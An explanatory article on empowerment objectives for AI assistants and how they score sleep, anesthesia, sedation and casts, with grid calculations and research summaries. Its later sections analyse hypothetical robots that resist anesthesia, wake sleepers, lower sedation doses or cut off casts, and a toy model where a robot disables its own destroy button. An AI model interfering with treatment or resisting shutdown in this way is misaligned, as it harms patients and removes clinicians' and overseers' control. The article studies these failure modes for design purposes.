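# Sleep, anesthesia and immobilizing treatment as temporary incapacity under empowerment objectives

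## Empowerment as a measure and as an assistant's goal

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much control someone has over what they will later perceive. It is high when a person can bring about many different results and tell them apart, and zero when every action leads to the same perceived result. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 with animals and robots in mind. Later researchers applied it to people and proposed assistants, first robots and then software, that act to keep a person's empowerment high whatever the person wants.

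People often give up most of their control when they sleep, go under general anesthesia, spend six weeks with a leg in plaster or spend a few days under sedation. These are periods of temporary incapacity, in which a person can do or perceive much less than usual before most or all of the capacity returns. An assistant that scores the person's situation during such a period may register a serious loss, and if its job is to prevent such losses, it may interfere with the operation or the sleep. Whether it would depends on the details of the measure.

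### States, actions and horizons

Work on empowerment divides time into steps. The state is everything about the world at one step that affects what happens next, including the person's own body. At each step the person takes an action. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the odds of taking each one. A robot's program is a policy, and a person's habits are loosely one too. The horizon is the number of future steps that a measure covers. Many measures also use a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a value once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, something that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 35% of its full value.

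### The definition

The formula comes from communication theory. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treat the world as a channel, like a telephone line, that runs from a person's actions to that person's senses. The person takes a sequence of actions and perceives a result some steps later. The more the result reveals about which sequence they chose, the more control they had over it.

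Mutual information puts a number on this. Write A for the sequence of actions and S for what the person perceives afterwards:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is an observer's uncertainty, in bits, about what the person will perceive, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer learns the actions. The difference is the part of the uncertainty that comes from the actions.

Mutual information depends on habit, though. Somebody who does the same thing every time sends no information, however many other things they could have done. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the best case. For a present state s, n-step empowerment is the maximum of the mutual information over every possible way of distributing probability across sequences of n actions:

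Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

Here Sₙ is what the person perceives n steps from now. In the standard version, the person chooses the whole sequence of actions in advance and does not adjust it.

Because the formula takes a maximum, it measures what a person could do, regardless of what they actually do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate this with a cliff. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment may favor a spot from which it could jump, because having that option is valuable, but it will not jump, since the fall would leave it broken or facing a long climb back. The calculation also assumes that the person is completely free to act, which fits poorly once the person is unconscious.

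Empowerment depends as much on perception as on action. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but that ability adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, their survey of the field, that the formula simplifies when every action has a certain outcome. Knowing the action then leaves no uncertainty about the result, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) is left to maximize. H(S) is greatest when all the reachable results are equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ of the number of results the person can reach and tell apart: one bit for two results, two bits for four, three for eight.

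Empowerment is lower when outcomes are unreliable. Suppose a person can press one of two buttons, and each lights its own lamp. The person's empowerment is one bit. If one press in ten lights the wrong lamp, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits, and if the lamps come on at random, it falls to zero, even though the person can still press either button.

### A person on a grid

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a 2005 companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of a person on an infinite square grid. At each step the person can move one cell left, right, forward or back, or stay put, and they always know where they are.

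After one step the person can be in any of 5 cells. In general there are 4 cells at a distance of one step, 8 at two, 12 at three, and so on, so the number of cells within n steps is

1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1

An agent can reach 13 cells in two steps and 61 in five, and log₂ 61 is 5.93 bits. The 3,125 possible sequences of five actions would give a score of 11.6 bits if each ended in a different cell, but most end in the same cells as others. For example, moving left then right ends in the same cell as staying put twice. Because the score is logarithmic, it also grows more slowly than the number of reachable cells. An agent can reach 841 cells in twenty steps, but the score is only 9.72 bits, and halving the number of reachable cells always lowers it by exactly one bit.

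Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. A box that cannot move blocks some routes, which slightly lowers the score of a person near it, to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the person can push and see raises the score to as much as 7.79 bits, because the person now controls where the box ends up as well as where they stand. If the person can push the box but cannot perceive it, the score returns to 5.93 bits everywhere, even though their physical power over the box is the same.

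Most practical work keeps n small because the number of action sequences multiplies with every step. On this grid, twenty steps allow about 95 trillion sequences. An assistant therefore usually computes a momentary score, the short-horizon n-step empowerment of the person's present state.

### From an agent's own control to a person's

The Hertfordshire group first looked for a general-purpose motive for organisms. A bacterium benefits from seeking sugar, a chimpanzee from seeking status and a person from seeking money, and in each case the benefit is a wider range of things the creature could do next. Klyubin and colleagues summarize this as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

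Salge and Polani had the robot compute the human's empowerment instead of its own. They wanted a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm. A robot cannot easily apply such a law because even lawyers dispute what "harm" means, but it can calculate empowerment without interpreting the word. In the simplest version, the robot predicts the state that each available action would produce, calculates the human's empowerment in that state, and takes the action with the highest result. If an action could lead to several states, the robot uses the average of the human's empowerment across them.

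In one of their simulations, a laser beam that is harmless to the robot blocks a person's path. The person's score is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets them through. Nobody programmed the robot to block lasers. The same calculation keeps it from crowding the person, because a nearby robot takes up cells the person could have used. The robot still has to recognize the person, know which actions are open to them and how they perceive the world, and predict what follows.

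These were demonstrations in simple simulated worlds. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, brought in learning and real users. They train an assistant by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and they add the human's empowerment to the reward:

R = R_original + c × E_human

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much the person's empowerment counts. Exact empowerment took too long to compute while a person was playing, so the lunar lander user study used a rough approximation, the spread of the final states that random actions lead to.

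*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) introduced effective empowerment, a variant computed from how the person actually behaves instead of from the best possible choice of actions. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a hiker. Empowerment in the original sense, which the paper calls potential empowerment, is highest on the summit, where every trail is open. Effective empowerment measures the hiker's actual use of the trails, so a policy that maximizes it sends the hiker down them in different directions.

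Myers and colleagues made this change because a learning program can observe what people do but has no samples of what they might do under some ideal policy. They also have the assistant maximize a discounted sum of these values over time, so that it can act now to help the person reach well-placed states later. They used this objective to train assistants for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game.

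Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained language models to help programmers. They reason that a programmer typing routine code has little empowerment, because each next word is predictable and so carries little information about where the program is going, and that the assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To build training examples, they cut an existing program at a random point and use a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. They keep the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold and train the assistant to produce only that stretch.

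In a blinded study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than the comparison system. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and Ellis and colleagues report that users accepted 8.08% of them, against 6.18% for the other system. They compute a rough estimate of an upper bound on effective empowerment, which is far from the 2005 formula and does not take a person's body into account. The study is good evidence that people like an assistant that leaves the decisions to them, but it provides little evidence about how a robot at a bedside would behave.

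### Why designers want it

All of this work is attractive because the assistant does not have to know the person's goal. The usual alternative is to infer the goal from behavior, which fails when people act erratically or when their real goal is not among the assistant's candidates. Du and colleagues compared the approaches in a grid world where heavy blocks surround a simulated person on four sides. The assistant can move the blocks but does not know which cell the person wants to reach.

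| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every cell on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Assistants that guessed the person's goal wrong tended to fail by moving a block onto the cell the person wanted. The empowerment assistant was slower but never did this. An assistant with a short, correct list of goals still outperformed it, so empowerment seems to be for cases where nobody can supply such a list.

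Some theory supports the hope that having options helps people reach their goals. Ji and colleagues prove that, in worlds with a finite number of states, high empowerment guarantees a certain ability to adapt to a goal that arrives later, provided that the possible goals favor no direction over another. Without that condition, the guarantee can vanish. Human goals surely do favor some directions, and Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a case in which a robot can give a person either a board of seven switches that do nothing useful or the means to reach any of four goals. Over three steps, counting every distinguishable course of events, the board gives the person 9 bits of empowerment and the means to reach the goals gives 3.70. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore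 hands over the board, and the person reaches none of the goals. For such reasons, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring power by the goals a person can attain.

Temporary incapacity raises a different difficulty, which would remain even if every option on the grid were worth having. Suppose a patient has agreed to have her gallbladder out. Until the anesthetist begins, she can sit up, ask a question or cancel the operation. Soon afterwards she can do none of these things and perceives nothing. Salge and colleagues equate vanishing empowerment with death, which is the standard reading in the literature when a person has no control over anything they perceive. They count it as a merit of the measure that whoever maximizes it will avoid dying. But this patient will be awake in the afternoon and, if all goes well, healthier than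 before.

Salge and Polani write that a robot that protects a person's empowerment might stop a bullet, but it would need a far longer horizon to allow for things that are bad for the person at first and good for them later. Suppose such a robot is in the operating room, with a horizon of a few steps. How far does the patient's empowerment fall when the drug takes effect, and does the fall give the robot a reason to stop the anesthetist? If it does, what would the robot have to compute instead to account for her waking up that afternoon?

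## How n-step empowerment scores a person who is asleep, anesthetized or in a cast

The formula doesn't specify which part of the gallbladder patient chooses actions, which part belongs to the body and its surroundings, or what she perceives, so the modeler has to decide. Anesthesia affects all three, so the same unconscious patient can score zero in one model and as much as a waking person in another.

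### Choice, effect and perception

Empowerment depends on a person choosing an action, the action changing something, and the person perceiving the change. If any one of these fails completely, the score is zero.

A leg cast limits only the effect of actions. The person chooses as freely as before and can perceive the results, but many actions no longer have their usual effect. Pain and weakness do much the same in the weeks after surgery. Light sedation somewhat impairs choice, action and perception, and the simplest model of it is one in which commands sometimes fail. Sleep stops deliberate choice and dulls perception, although for much of the night the muscles could carry out commands if the brain issued them. General anesthesia stops choice and perception far more thoroughly. If the anesthetist also gives a neuromuscular blocker, a drug that keeps nerves from working the muscles, actions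 lose their effect as well.

It is hard to tell from the outside why a person has stopped responding. In *Evaluation of Anesthetic Specific EEG Dynamics during State Transitions*, a 2021 study, clinicians gave patients 20 mg of the anesthetic propofol every 30 seconds, while investigators asked the patients every 15 seconds to squeeze a hand. The investigators recorded loss of responsiveness when a patient first failed to squeeze after a repeated command. A patient who does not squeeze may not have heard the request, may be unable to decide anything, or may be unable to move. A robot that can observe only the patient's behavior would also have difficulty telling these causes apart.

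Modelers also differ over what counts as perception. Early work on empowerment assumed that the agent could see the entire state of the world. As *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out, empowerment then measures the agent's influence on the world, whether or not the agent could notice it. In such a model, a sleeper's closed eyes do not lower their score.

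The score also depends on what the person knows about their starting state. Suppose a patient wakes holding a two-button handset for the bed and cannot tell which way up it is. A nurse who can see the handset would credit her with one bit, because one button raises the bed and the other lowers it. To the patient, each button is equally likely to raise or lower the bed, so her score is zero. Salge and colleagues report that a score computed without knowledge of the present state never exceeds the average score computed with it. An assistant that can see more than a confused patient may therefore credit her with more control than she could use.

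### If sleep belongs to the controller

The formula assumes that a person is completely free to act, which Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call the free choice assumption. It applies to what Salge and Polani call the controller, the part that selects actions. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) explains how the assumption works in the calculation. To score a state, the modeler disconnects the person's senses from their actions and replaces whatever the person would have done with sequences of actions that nobody ever carries out.

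Now suppose that sleep is a fact about the controller, so that a sleeper is somebody whose current rule for acting is "lie still". The formula throws that rule away along with every other habit. On the grid of Klyubin and colleagues, the sleeper therefore scores 5.93 bits over five steps, exactly as if awake. (This figure and the others below for sleep, sedation and casts are illustrations of the formula and do not come from published experiments.)

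Under the free-controller reading, a sleeper scores above zero only if the model also treats her as perceiving where she ends up. That assumption is generous, and it fits ordinary sleep better than general anesthesia. The reading cannot raise the score of a patient who has had a neuromuscular blocker, because her commands would move nothing.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading by quoting an earlier researcher, Philippe Capdepuy, who wrote of empowerment that "The actual controller of the agent is not considered." However, *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) notes that the original definition requires an agent that can produce and execute n actions in every state. A sleeper cannot do that, so the definition either does not apply to her or applies to an idealized person in her place.

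If fire will reach a sleeper's bed in four steps, the free-controller reading still counts the escape routes she would have if she were awake. An assistant that relied on this score would have little reason to wake her.

### If commands have no effect during sleep

The other obvious choice is to treat sleep as part of the state of the world, which already includes the person's body. While the person is asleep, no command has any effect. Abel and colleagues point out more generally that in some environments every agent has zero empowerment, however capable it is, because nothing it does affects what it observes.

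In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, the robot switches off whenever it is within a set distance of a person, and they score its empowerment there as zero. They do not consider what the robot could do if its controller could still choose actions inside a body with no power. If an inactive robot scores zero, it seems consistent to give an anesthetized patient the same score.

With a five-step horizon, each step of sleep leaves the person one fewer step in which to move. If she can move normally as soon as she wakes, the scores are as follows.

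| Steps until waking | Places within reach at step five | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (awake now) | 61 | 5.93 |
| 1 | 41 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 25 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 5 or more | 1 | 0 |

The first step of sleep lowers the score by 0.57 bits and the fifth lowers it by 2.32. A short nap therefore has little effect, but the score drops steeply as the time of waking nears the end of the horizon. If the person wakes after the horizon ends, the score is zero however long the sleep lasts.

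An unconscious person and a dead one both score exactly zero, because only one result is possible at step five, whatever either does. If a step lasts one minute, a patient with six minutes of anesthesia left scores the same as one with six hours left or one who has died. An assistant that compared states by this number alone would record no loss if a deeply anesthetized patient died, which is a serious defect in a measure meant to protect people. The free-controller reading avoids this defect for a sleeper, since it gives her a score of 5.93 bits, which she would lose if she died. A horizon that reaches past waking would also separate sleep from death, but it has a drawback that a later section discusses.

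A cast leaves some commands working. In one simple model, the person can move only along a line, perhaps between a bed and a chair. They can end up at any of 11 places in five steps, for a score of 3.46 bits, a loss of 2.47. Oddly, a fully conscious person in a cast therefore scores lower than a sleeper who will wake in three steps, who scores 3.70. The score depends only on where the person could be at step five, so being awake before then adds nothing in itself.

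The score changes if the same injury is modeled differently. A person on crutches might be able to move in any direction but need two steps to cover one cell. They can then complete two moves within the horizon and reach 13 cells, which gives a score of 3.70 bits, the same as that sleeper's.

The result also depends on which of the person's senses the model includes. Salge and Polani warn that this choice determines which human capacities a robot will protect, and that an agent with only position sensors will value only mobility. If the model records only position, a person with a broken wrist in plaster still scores 5.93 bits, as if nothing were lost. Including other activities changes the proportion lost. Suppose the person with the leg cast also has a phone and can bring up any one of 1,024 pages while moving about. The phone adds 10 bits both with and without the cast, so the loss is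 still 2.47 bits, but it is now 16% of the healthy score instead of 42%.

### Sedation as unreliable commands

Suppose a lightly sedated person has four commands, each for a different destination, and each command fails half the time and visibly leaves her where she was. Awake, she would score two bits. If she uses the four commands equally often while sedated, she ends up at each destination one time in eight and stays put one time in two. That makes H(S), the uncertainty about where she will be, 2 bits. An observer who knows the command still does not know whether it will work, so H(S | A) is 1 bit. The difference is 1 bit, and no other mixture of commands does better. In general, a failure rate f leaves

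(1 − f) × log₂(number of destinations)

Letting her stay put on purpose adds nothing here, because a deliberate stay looks the same as a failed move.

The score depends on the failures being visible. If a failed command instead sent her to one of the four destinations at random, the result would no longer show whether the command had worked. The score would then be only 0.45 bits, less than half what it is with visible failures, even though commands would fail just as often.

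The standard formula probably understates what a sedated person can do over several steps, because it fixes all the actions in advance. A patient who sees her hand miss a glass can reach for it again. Tiomkin and colleagues argue that this formula is likely to underestimate control when an agent could correct for random disturbances. Their alternative, process empowerment, allows later actions to respond to earlier results. When the outcome of each action is certain, it gives the same values as the standard formula, so it would not change the grid figures for sleep and casts.

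### If only actual behavior counts

Effective empowerment, as used in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, has no free controller. It is based on the mutual information between the person's present action and their state at a randomly drawn later time. Ellis and colleagues point out that this information cannot exceed the uncertainty about the action. A sleeper who is certain to lie still therefore scores zero, and one who turns over in one step out of a hundred scores at most 0.08 bits.

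Under this definition, a longer horizon does not raise the score of the sleeping state, because only the present action counts and lying still gives no information about tomorrow. The assistant's objective accounts for waking separately, through the sum over later states.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that covers a whole sequence of actions and the state that follows it. Under this version, a person who wakes after three of five steps can score up to 3.70 bits if they move unpredictably enough. Yang and colleagues train the assistant with this value as its reward at every step, so the assistant would receive a long run of near-zero rewards while a user slept through the night.

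Yang and colleagues also suggest that, of two agents locked in separate rooms, one with a key has more effective empowerment than one without, even if it chooses not to leave. This claim fits the original measure better than their own formula, under which a key the agent never uses adds nothing because it has no influence on the agent's actual behavior. The same reasoning applies to a sleeper's ability to walk.

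A person who is awake can also score zero. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a footballer in front of an open goal, who could send the ball almost anywhere but has only one option because they want to score. In their simulation, an animal that always seeks cheese has zero "actual" empowerment, although it could do other things. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that, once the goal is known, a person who pursues it in a fully predictable way generates no information through their actions. Someone who gets up and walks to the bathroom by the usual route can therefore score as low as someone still in bed.

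The two differ when an observer does not know the goal. If a waking person is equally likely to be heading for any of four rooms, their walk carries two bits of information about which room, whereas a sleeper's stillness carries none. Over a day, most people will score higher awake than asleep, though at a given moment they may not. Under this reading, a low score means that the person's behavior is predictable, and it is not evidence that they have lost a capacity.

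The table compares the readings for a five-step horizon. The last column uses the version that covers a whole sequence of actions.

| | Free-controller reading | No-effect reading | Actual-behavior reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sleep is | A habit, which the formula ignores | A state in which commands do nothing | Behavior with almost no variety |
| Awake and free to move | 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits | 0 to 5.93 bits |
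| Asleep, waking after three steps | 5.93 bits | 3.70 bits | 0 to 3.70 bits |
| Asleep for five steps or more | 5.93 bits | 0 | About 0 |
| Awake with a leg in a cast | 3.46 bits | 3.46 bits | 0 to 3.46 bits |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the free-controller reading scores a dead person at zero, but only because a dead body cannot carry out commands. This reading depends on clearly distinguishing an idle controller from a body that no longer works, and anesthesia partly fits both descriptions.

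Abel and colleagues' definition of empowerment makes the disagreement easier to see because it takes the maximum over a set of possible controllers that the modeler chooses. Including every conceivable controller gives the free-controller reading. If the set contains only the person's actual controller, there is nothing to maximize over, and the result depends on actual behavior. If the set contains controllers that are limited to what a sleeping brain could do until the person wakes and can choose freely afterward, the grid scores are the same as under the no-effect reading.

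It remains unclear which set to use for a patient on an operating table. Wilson and colleagues say that the ideal would be "true" empowerment, meaning what an agent can actually do given its beliefs and preferences, but that they have no working definition of it. For general anesthesia, the no-effect reading seems the most defensible of the three as an account of the present moment. It correctly describes the patient as unable to do anything now, and it does not count a waking person's routine as helplessness. The rest of this section uses this reading.

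### A patient who is paralyzed but aware

A patient paralyzed by a neuromuscular blocker scores zero, whether they have had enough anesthetic to be unconscious or so little that they can hear the surgeon. The free-controller and actual-behavior readings both give this score, because with the blocker in place no command from the brain changes anything the patient perceives.

Patients do sometimes become aware during general anesthesia, though rarely. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) reports results from a national audit in the United Kingdom, the largest study of this accidental awareness. The rate was about 1 in 8,000 when patients received a neuromuscular blocker and 1 in 136,000 when they did not. Only patients who had received a blocker were psychologically traumatized. Patients found the paralysis more distressing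 than any pain, because they recognized pain, but being unable to move was new to them and made them feel entombed. Some later developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

A score of zero fits the aware patient. She is trying to act and nothing happens, and this kind of helplessness made control seem worth measuring. The unconscious patient does not experience that helplessness, and her paralysis is part of an operation that is going to plan. Because she also scores zero, an assistant that relied on the score could not tell which patient needed help.

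The difference doesn't affect the score because the formula covers only the part of the loop that runs through the outside world. The aware patient can still count the seconds or try to remember a song, but these acts stay inside her head and add no bits to her score. The score also doesn't depend on whether an unchangeable experience is pleasant or terrible. Wilson and colleagues' simulation contains a trap where the animal receives the same thing forever, whatever it does. Empowerment there is zero whether that thing is cheese or an electric shock.

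Wilson and colleagues also define subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about what its actions do. This measure might briefly give the two patients different scores, since someone who has just become aware may expect to be able to move. After a few failed attempts, her beliefs would be accurate and her score would be zero too.

Anesthetists can keep the channel open with the isolated forearm technique, described in the 2019 review *General Anesthesia*. They inflate a cuff around the upper arm before giving the blocker. The cuff keeps the drug out of the forearm, so an aware patient can squeeze a hand on request. If she can feel herself squeeze or hear the anesthetist react, she has two distinguishable results and scores one bit, while an unconscious patient still scores zero. The review cites a 5% incidence of this kind of awareness immediately after insertion of a breathing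 tube, and a higher one in younger patients. This is far above the 1 in 8,000 rate based on recall, because patients rarely remember such episodes. An audit of what patients recall, or an assistant that waited for complaints, would miss most of them.

A person who can make only small signals can still score high if somebody is there to act on them. In *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic*, a study of ventilated intensive care patients with spinal cord injuries, patients could consent by nodding or blinking. Suppose a nurse asks such a patient five yes-or-no questions and writes the answers on a board that he can see. There are 32 possible sets of answers, so he scores 5 bits, not far below the 5.93 of a person walking freely on the grid. If the nurse leaves, the patient's score may drop to zero, even though his body hasn't changed.

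A measure of how much the world affects a patient would directly distinguish the aware patient on the operating table from the unconscious one. Abel and colleagues call this plasticity, the information that flows from what an agent observes to what it does. They also mention a variant that tracks the agent's internal state instead of its actions. The surgeon's words change the aware patient's state of mind and presumably leave the unconscious patient's almost unchanged, so the variant would give them different scores. But a high score would not show that anything was wrong, since a patient enjoying music would also score high. Abel and colleagues also speculate that a system is an agent only if it has both plasticity and empowerment. Taken literally, that would mean the aware patient stops being an agent until the blocker wears off, which is hard to accept.

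### When the score falls

If outcomes are deterministic, n-step empowerment falls exactly when the person could bring about fewer distinguishable results at step n. If outcomes are partly random, it falls when the most informative mixture of actions would carry less information to what the person then perceives. Feeling unwell affects the score only if it has one of these effects.

The score therefore doesn't reflect some real incapacities. A patient who has to rest after every ten steps can still reach all 61 cells in five steps, and still scores 5.93 bits. Salge and colleagues note that with a horizon of one step, an agent in a cell with walls one step away can score the same as an agent in an open field. With a short horizon, the score may leave out most of what people find hard in the weeks after surgery, when they can do many things but can't keep most of them up for long.

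The score can also change well before the person does, because it depends only on what the person perceives at step n. Suppose the gallbladder patient is about to receive the injection, the horizon is five steps, and she will be unconscious by the fifth step unless she objects. Objecting takes one step and leaves four in which to move, so she can reach 41 places. Letting the anesthetist go ahead adds one more possible result, unconsciousness. With 42 results to choose from, she scores 5.39 bits, only slightly less than a person with no operation ahead of them.

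Once the drug is in the patient's vein and she can no longer stop it by objecting, every sequence of actions leads to the same blank state at step five. Her score is therefore zero, even though she may keep talking to the anesthetist for another step or two. The score also recovers early, rising to 2.32 bits while she is still unconscious, with four steps of anesthesia remaining.

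## Whether an assistant would resist

A low score does not by itself make an assistant do anything. Getting from the gallbladder patient's falling score to a robot that hides the anesthetist's syringe takes an argument with four premises:

1. The person's score falls when the episode begins.
2. The assistant does not look past the episode to the recovery.
3. The assistant can influence whether the episode happens or how long it lasts.
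4. Nothing else in the assistant's objective outweighs the fall.

An assistant that meets all four conditions prefers to prevent the episode or cut it short, because it ranks outcomes by a score and avoids those that score low. It is much less clear that any actual assistant meets all four, and a designer who wants to avoid this preference only has to ensure that one condition isn't met.

### The greedy rule

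Salge and Polani's robot is the simplest one that fits the argument. They call its rule greedy because it ranks actions only by the person's average score in the next state. What happens to the person after that counts only if it falls within the n steps that each score covers.

Under this rule, an agent can value having an option that isn't worth using, such as the jump in Salge and Polani's cliff example. If its footing is unreliable, the agent stays slightly back from the edge because it might fall.

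Sleep works the same way. (This section's figures for sleep, surgery, sedation and casts are again illustrations, using the grid, a five-step horizon and the no-effect reading, on which a sleeper's commands do nothing.) A woman who is awake and cannot fall asleep can reach 61 places and scores 5.93 bits. If she can also choose to fall asleep, that adds a 62nd result and raises her score to 5.95. Once she is asleep and at least five steps from waking, her score is zero. A greedy robot therefore has a small reason (0.02 bits) to make her a bed and a large reason (5.93 bits) to keep her from using it. If she is so drowsy that she might fall asleep without meaning to, she is like the agent with unreliable footing, and the robot also has reason to keep her away from places where she might doze off, such as an armchair.

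The robot's incentive to wake a sleeper depends on how much longer she would sleep. Waking her gains 0.57 bits if she would have woken one step later, 2.23 bits if three steps later, and 5.93 bits if five or more steps later. With one-minute steps, the gain stays at 5.93 bits until the last few minutes of the night.

### Bedtime, surgery, intensive care and a cast

At bedtime, the robot would probably resist in small ways. It might turn the lights back on, start a conversation or shake the bed. It would repeat this each time the person dozed off, because a score with a short horizon doesn't count the next day's exhaustion.

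Timing matters more before surgery. The gallbladder patient scores 5.39 bits while she can still object and zero once the drug is in her vein. A greedy robot therefore has little reason to interfere with the consent form, the fasting or the ride to the operating room. It has a strong reason to interfere only at the last step, when the anesthetist reaches for the syringe, which is about the worst time to do so. The patient's score is 5.39 rather than 5.93 only because objecting takes up one of her five steps. If she could object while doing something else, the pending operation would raise her score slightly, and the robot would have a reason to keep it scheduled until the injection.

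Salge and Polani also describe an agent that scores many possible states in advance and plans a route to the best one. They consider this infeasible in general. An assistant that could do it with a short-horizon score could start resisting much earlier, for instance by rescheduling the appointment.

In intensive care the patient may already be sedated, so resistance would mean lowering the dose. A lightly sedated person whose four commands fail half the time scores 1 bit. If the robot lowers the dose until only a quarter fail, she scores 1.5 bits. Each small reduction raises her score, so the robot could gradually undo the treatment without refusing anything.

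A deeply unconscious patient's empowerment score is zero, and it stays at zero unless the robot can wake her within the horizon. If the robot cannot, all its actions score the same, so it has no reason to interfere with her treatment or to protect her breathing tube.

The argument is weakest for a cast. A person with a leg in plaster scores 3.46 bits against 5.93 for a healthy person, but the robot can only choose between a broken leg in plaster and a broken leg without it. If its model of the body is right, the leg will not bear weight either way, so cutting off the plaster gains nothing. If its model wrongly predicted that the leg would work normally without the plaster, the robot would expect to gain 2.47 bits and would try to cut the plaster off. The danger here comes more from a bad model of the injury than from a short horizon.

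A person in a cast is awake, so the robot can raise their empowerment score without removing the cast. A phone that can open any of 1,024 pages adds 10 bits, four times what the cast takes away. A greedy robot that can either fetch the phone or cut off the cast will fetch the phone first. A phone would not raise an unconscious patient's score, because the robot can do that only by waking her.

### Where the argument can fail

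A person's score might not fall at all when she sleeps. On the free-controller reading, a sleeper keeps her 5.93 bits, and existing programs are closer to this reading than one would expect from their formulas. To score a person on a grid, Du and colleagues sample 1,000 random courses of movement and assume that the person can step into any free neighboring cell. Yang and colleagues define their score by the person's actual behavior, but their program estimates it by having everyone move at random. Neither simulation includes sleep. If a simulated person fell asleep, the assistant would keep scoring her as awake until a programmer specified that a sleeper's moves fail. Such an assistant might leave sleepers alone because it could not tell that they were asleep.

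An assistant might also consider a person's power after the incapacity ends. Salge and Polani's robot does not, as they acknowledge when discussing its horizon, but Heitzig and Potham's objective covers people's power at all later times. They analyze a robot whose help gives a person more power, and which can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings of their model, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because a pause deprives the person of its help only temporarily, while destruction does so permanently. It may also disable the pause button if it expects people to press either button too often, or if they would lose too much power without its help. This is a mathematical result about a toy model in which the robot, rather than a patient, goes offline, but it is a case where an assistant accepts a temporary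 loss of human power and refuses a permanent one.

Many assistants cannot influence the episode. The environment of Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant contains only the text of a program. The assistant can only suggest more text, and the programmer accepts the suggestion, rejects it or declares the program finished. Nothing in the environment represents the programmer's body, so the assistant has no reason to keep the programmer up late and cannot do so on purpose.

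Distance limits a robot in a similar way. In Salge and Polani's laser simulation, the robot's position does not affect the person's score when the robot is far away, and the robot has a reason to block the beam only when the person is close enough to cross it. A greedy robot at the far end of a hospital corridor would not resist an operation it could not affect with its next action. An assistant that runs the bedroom lights or an infusion pump has far more opportunity to resist.

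Finally, another term in the objective may outweigh the fall in the patient's score. Suppose an assistant earns 3 points for following a clinician's instruction and loses c points for every bit that the score falls. Anesthesia lowers the score by 5.93 bits, so the assistant resists it only if c is above 0.51. A nap that lasts one step lowers the score by 0.57 bits, so the assistant resists it only if c is above 5.3. If c is between 0.51 and 5.3, the assistant would allow the nap but resist the anesthesia.

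Salge and Polani warn against ranking human empowerment strictly first, rather than weighting the robot's aims against each other. Some action nearly always raises the person's empowerment a little, so the robot would hardly ever get to its second aim. Under such a ranking, the robot would resist even a nap.

Salge and Polani also describe a computer-game companion for which a second aim did outweigh a temporary drop in empowerment. When the companion maximized only its own two-step empowerment, it would not follow the player into a narrow corridor, where it would have had few moves. It followed once its objective also included its influence on what the player perceived. The case is only loosely similar to the patient's, because the drop was in the companion's own empowerment, but the refusal was short-sighted in the same way, and adding the second aim fixed it without a longer horizon.

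### The lander that would not land

No published experiment seems to have tested an empowerment-maximizing assistant with a person who falls asleep or is anesthetized. The closest evidence on resistance comes from Du and colleagues' lunar lander study, in which a person and a software copilot shared the controls of a simulated spacecraft.

The player must land the craft between two flags using a main thruster and two side thrusters. The copilot receives the craft's position and motion and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags. It can replace a command that it rates as clearly worse than another. One version of the copilot received reward only for the game itself, mainly for landing in the right place. The other also received a bonus for the player's control, which Du and colleagues estimated from the spread of 10 random courses of action.

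Twenty people aged 21 to 49 took part. After 25 practice games, each played 50 games with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They said it kept the craft steadier but gave them less control over the side thrusters.

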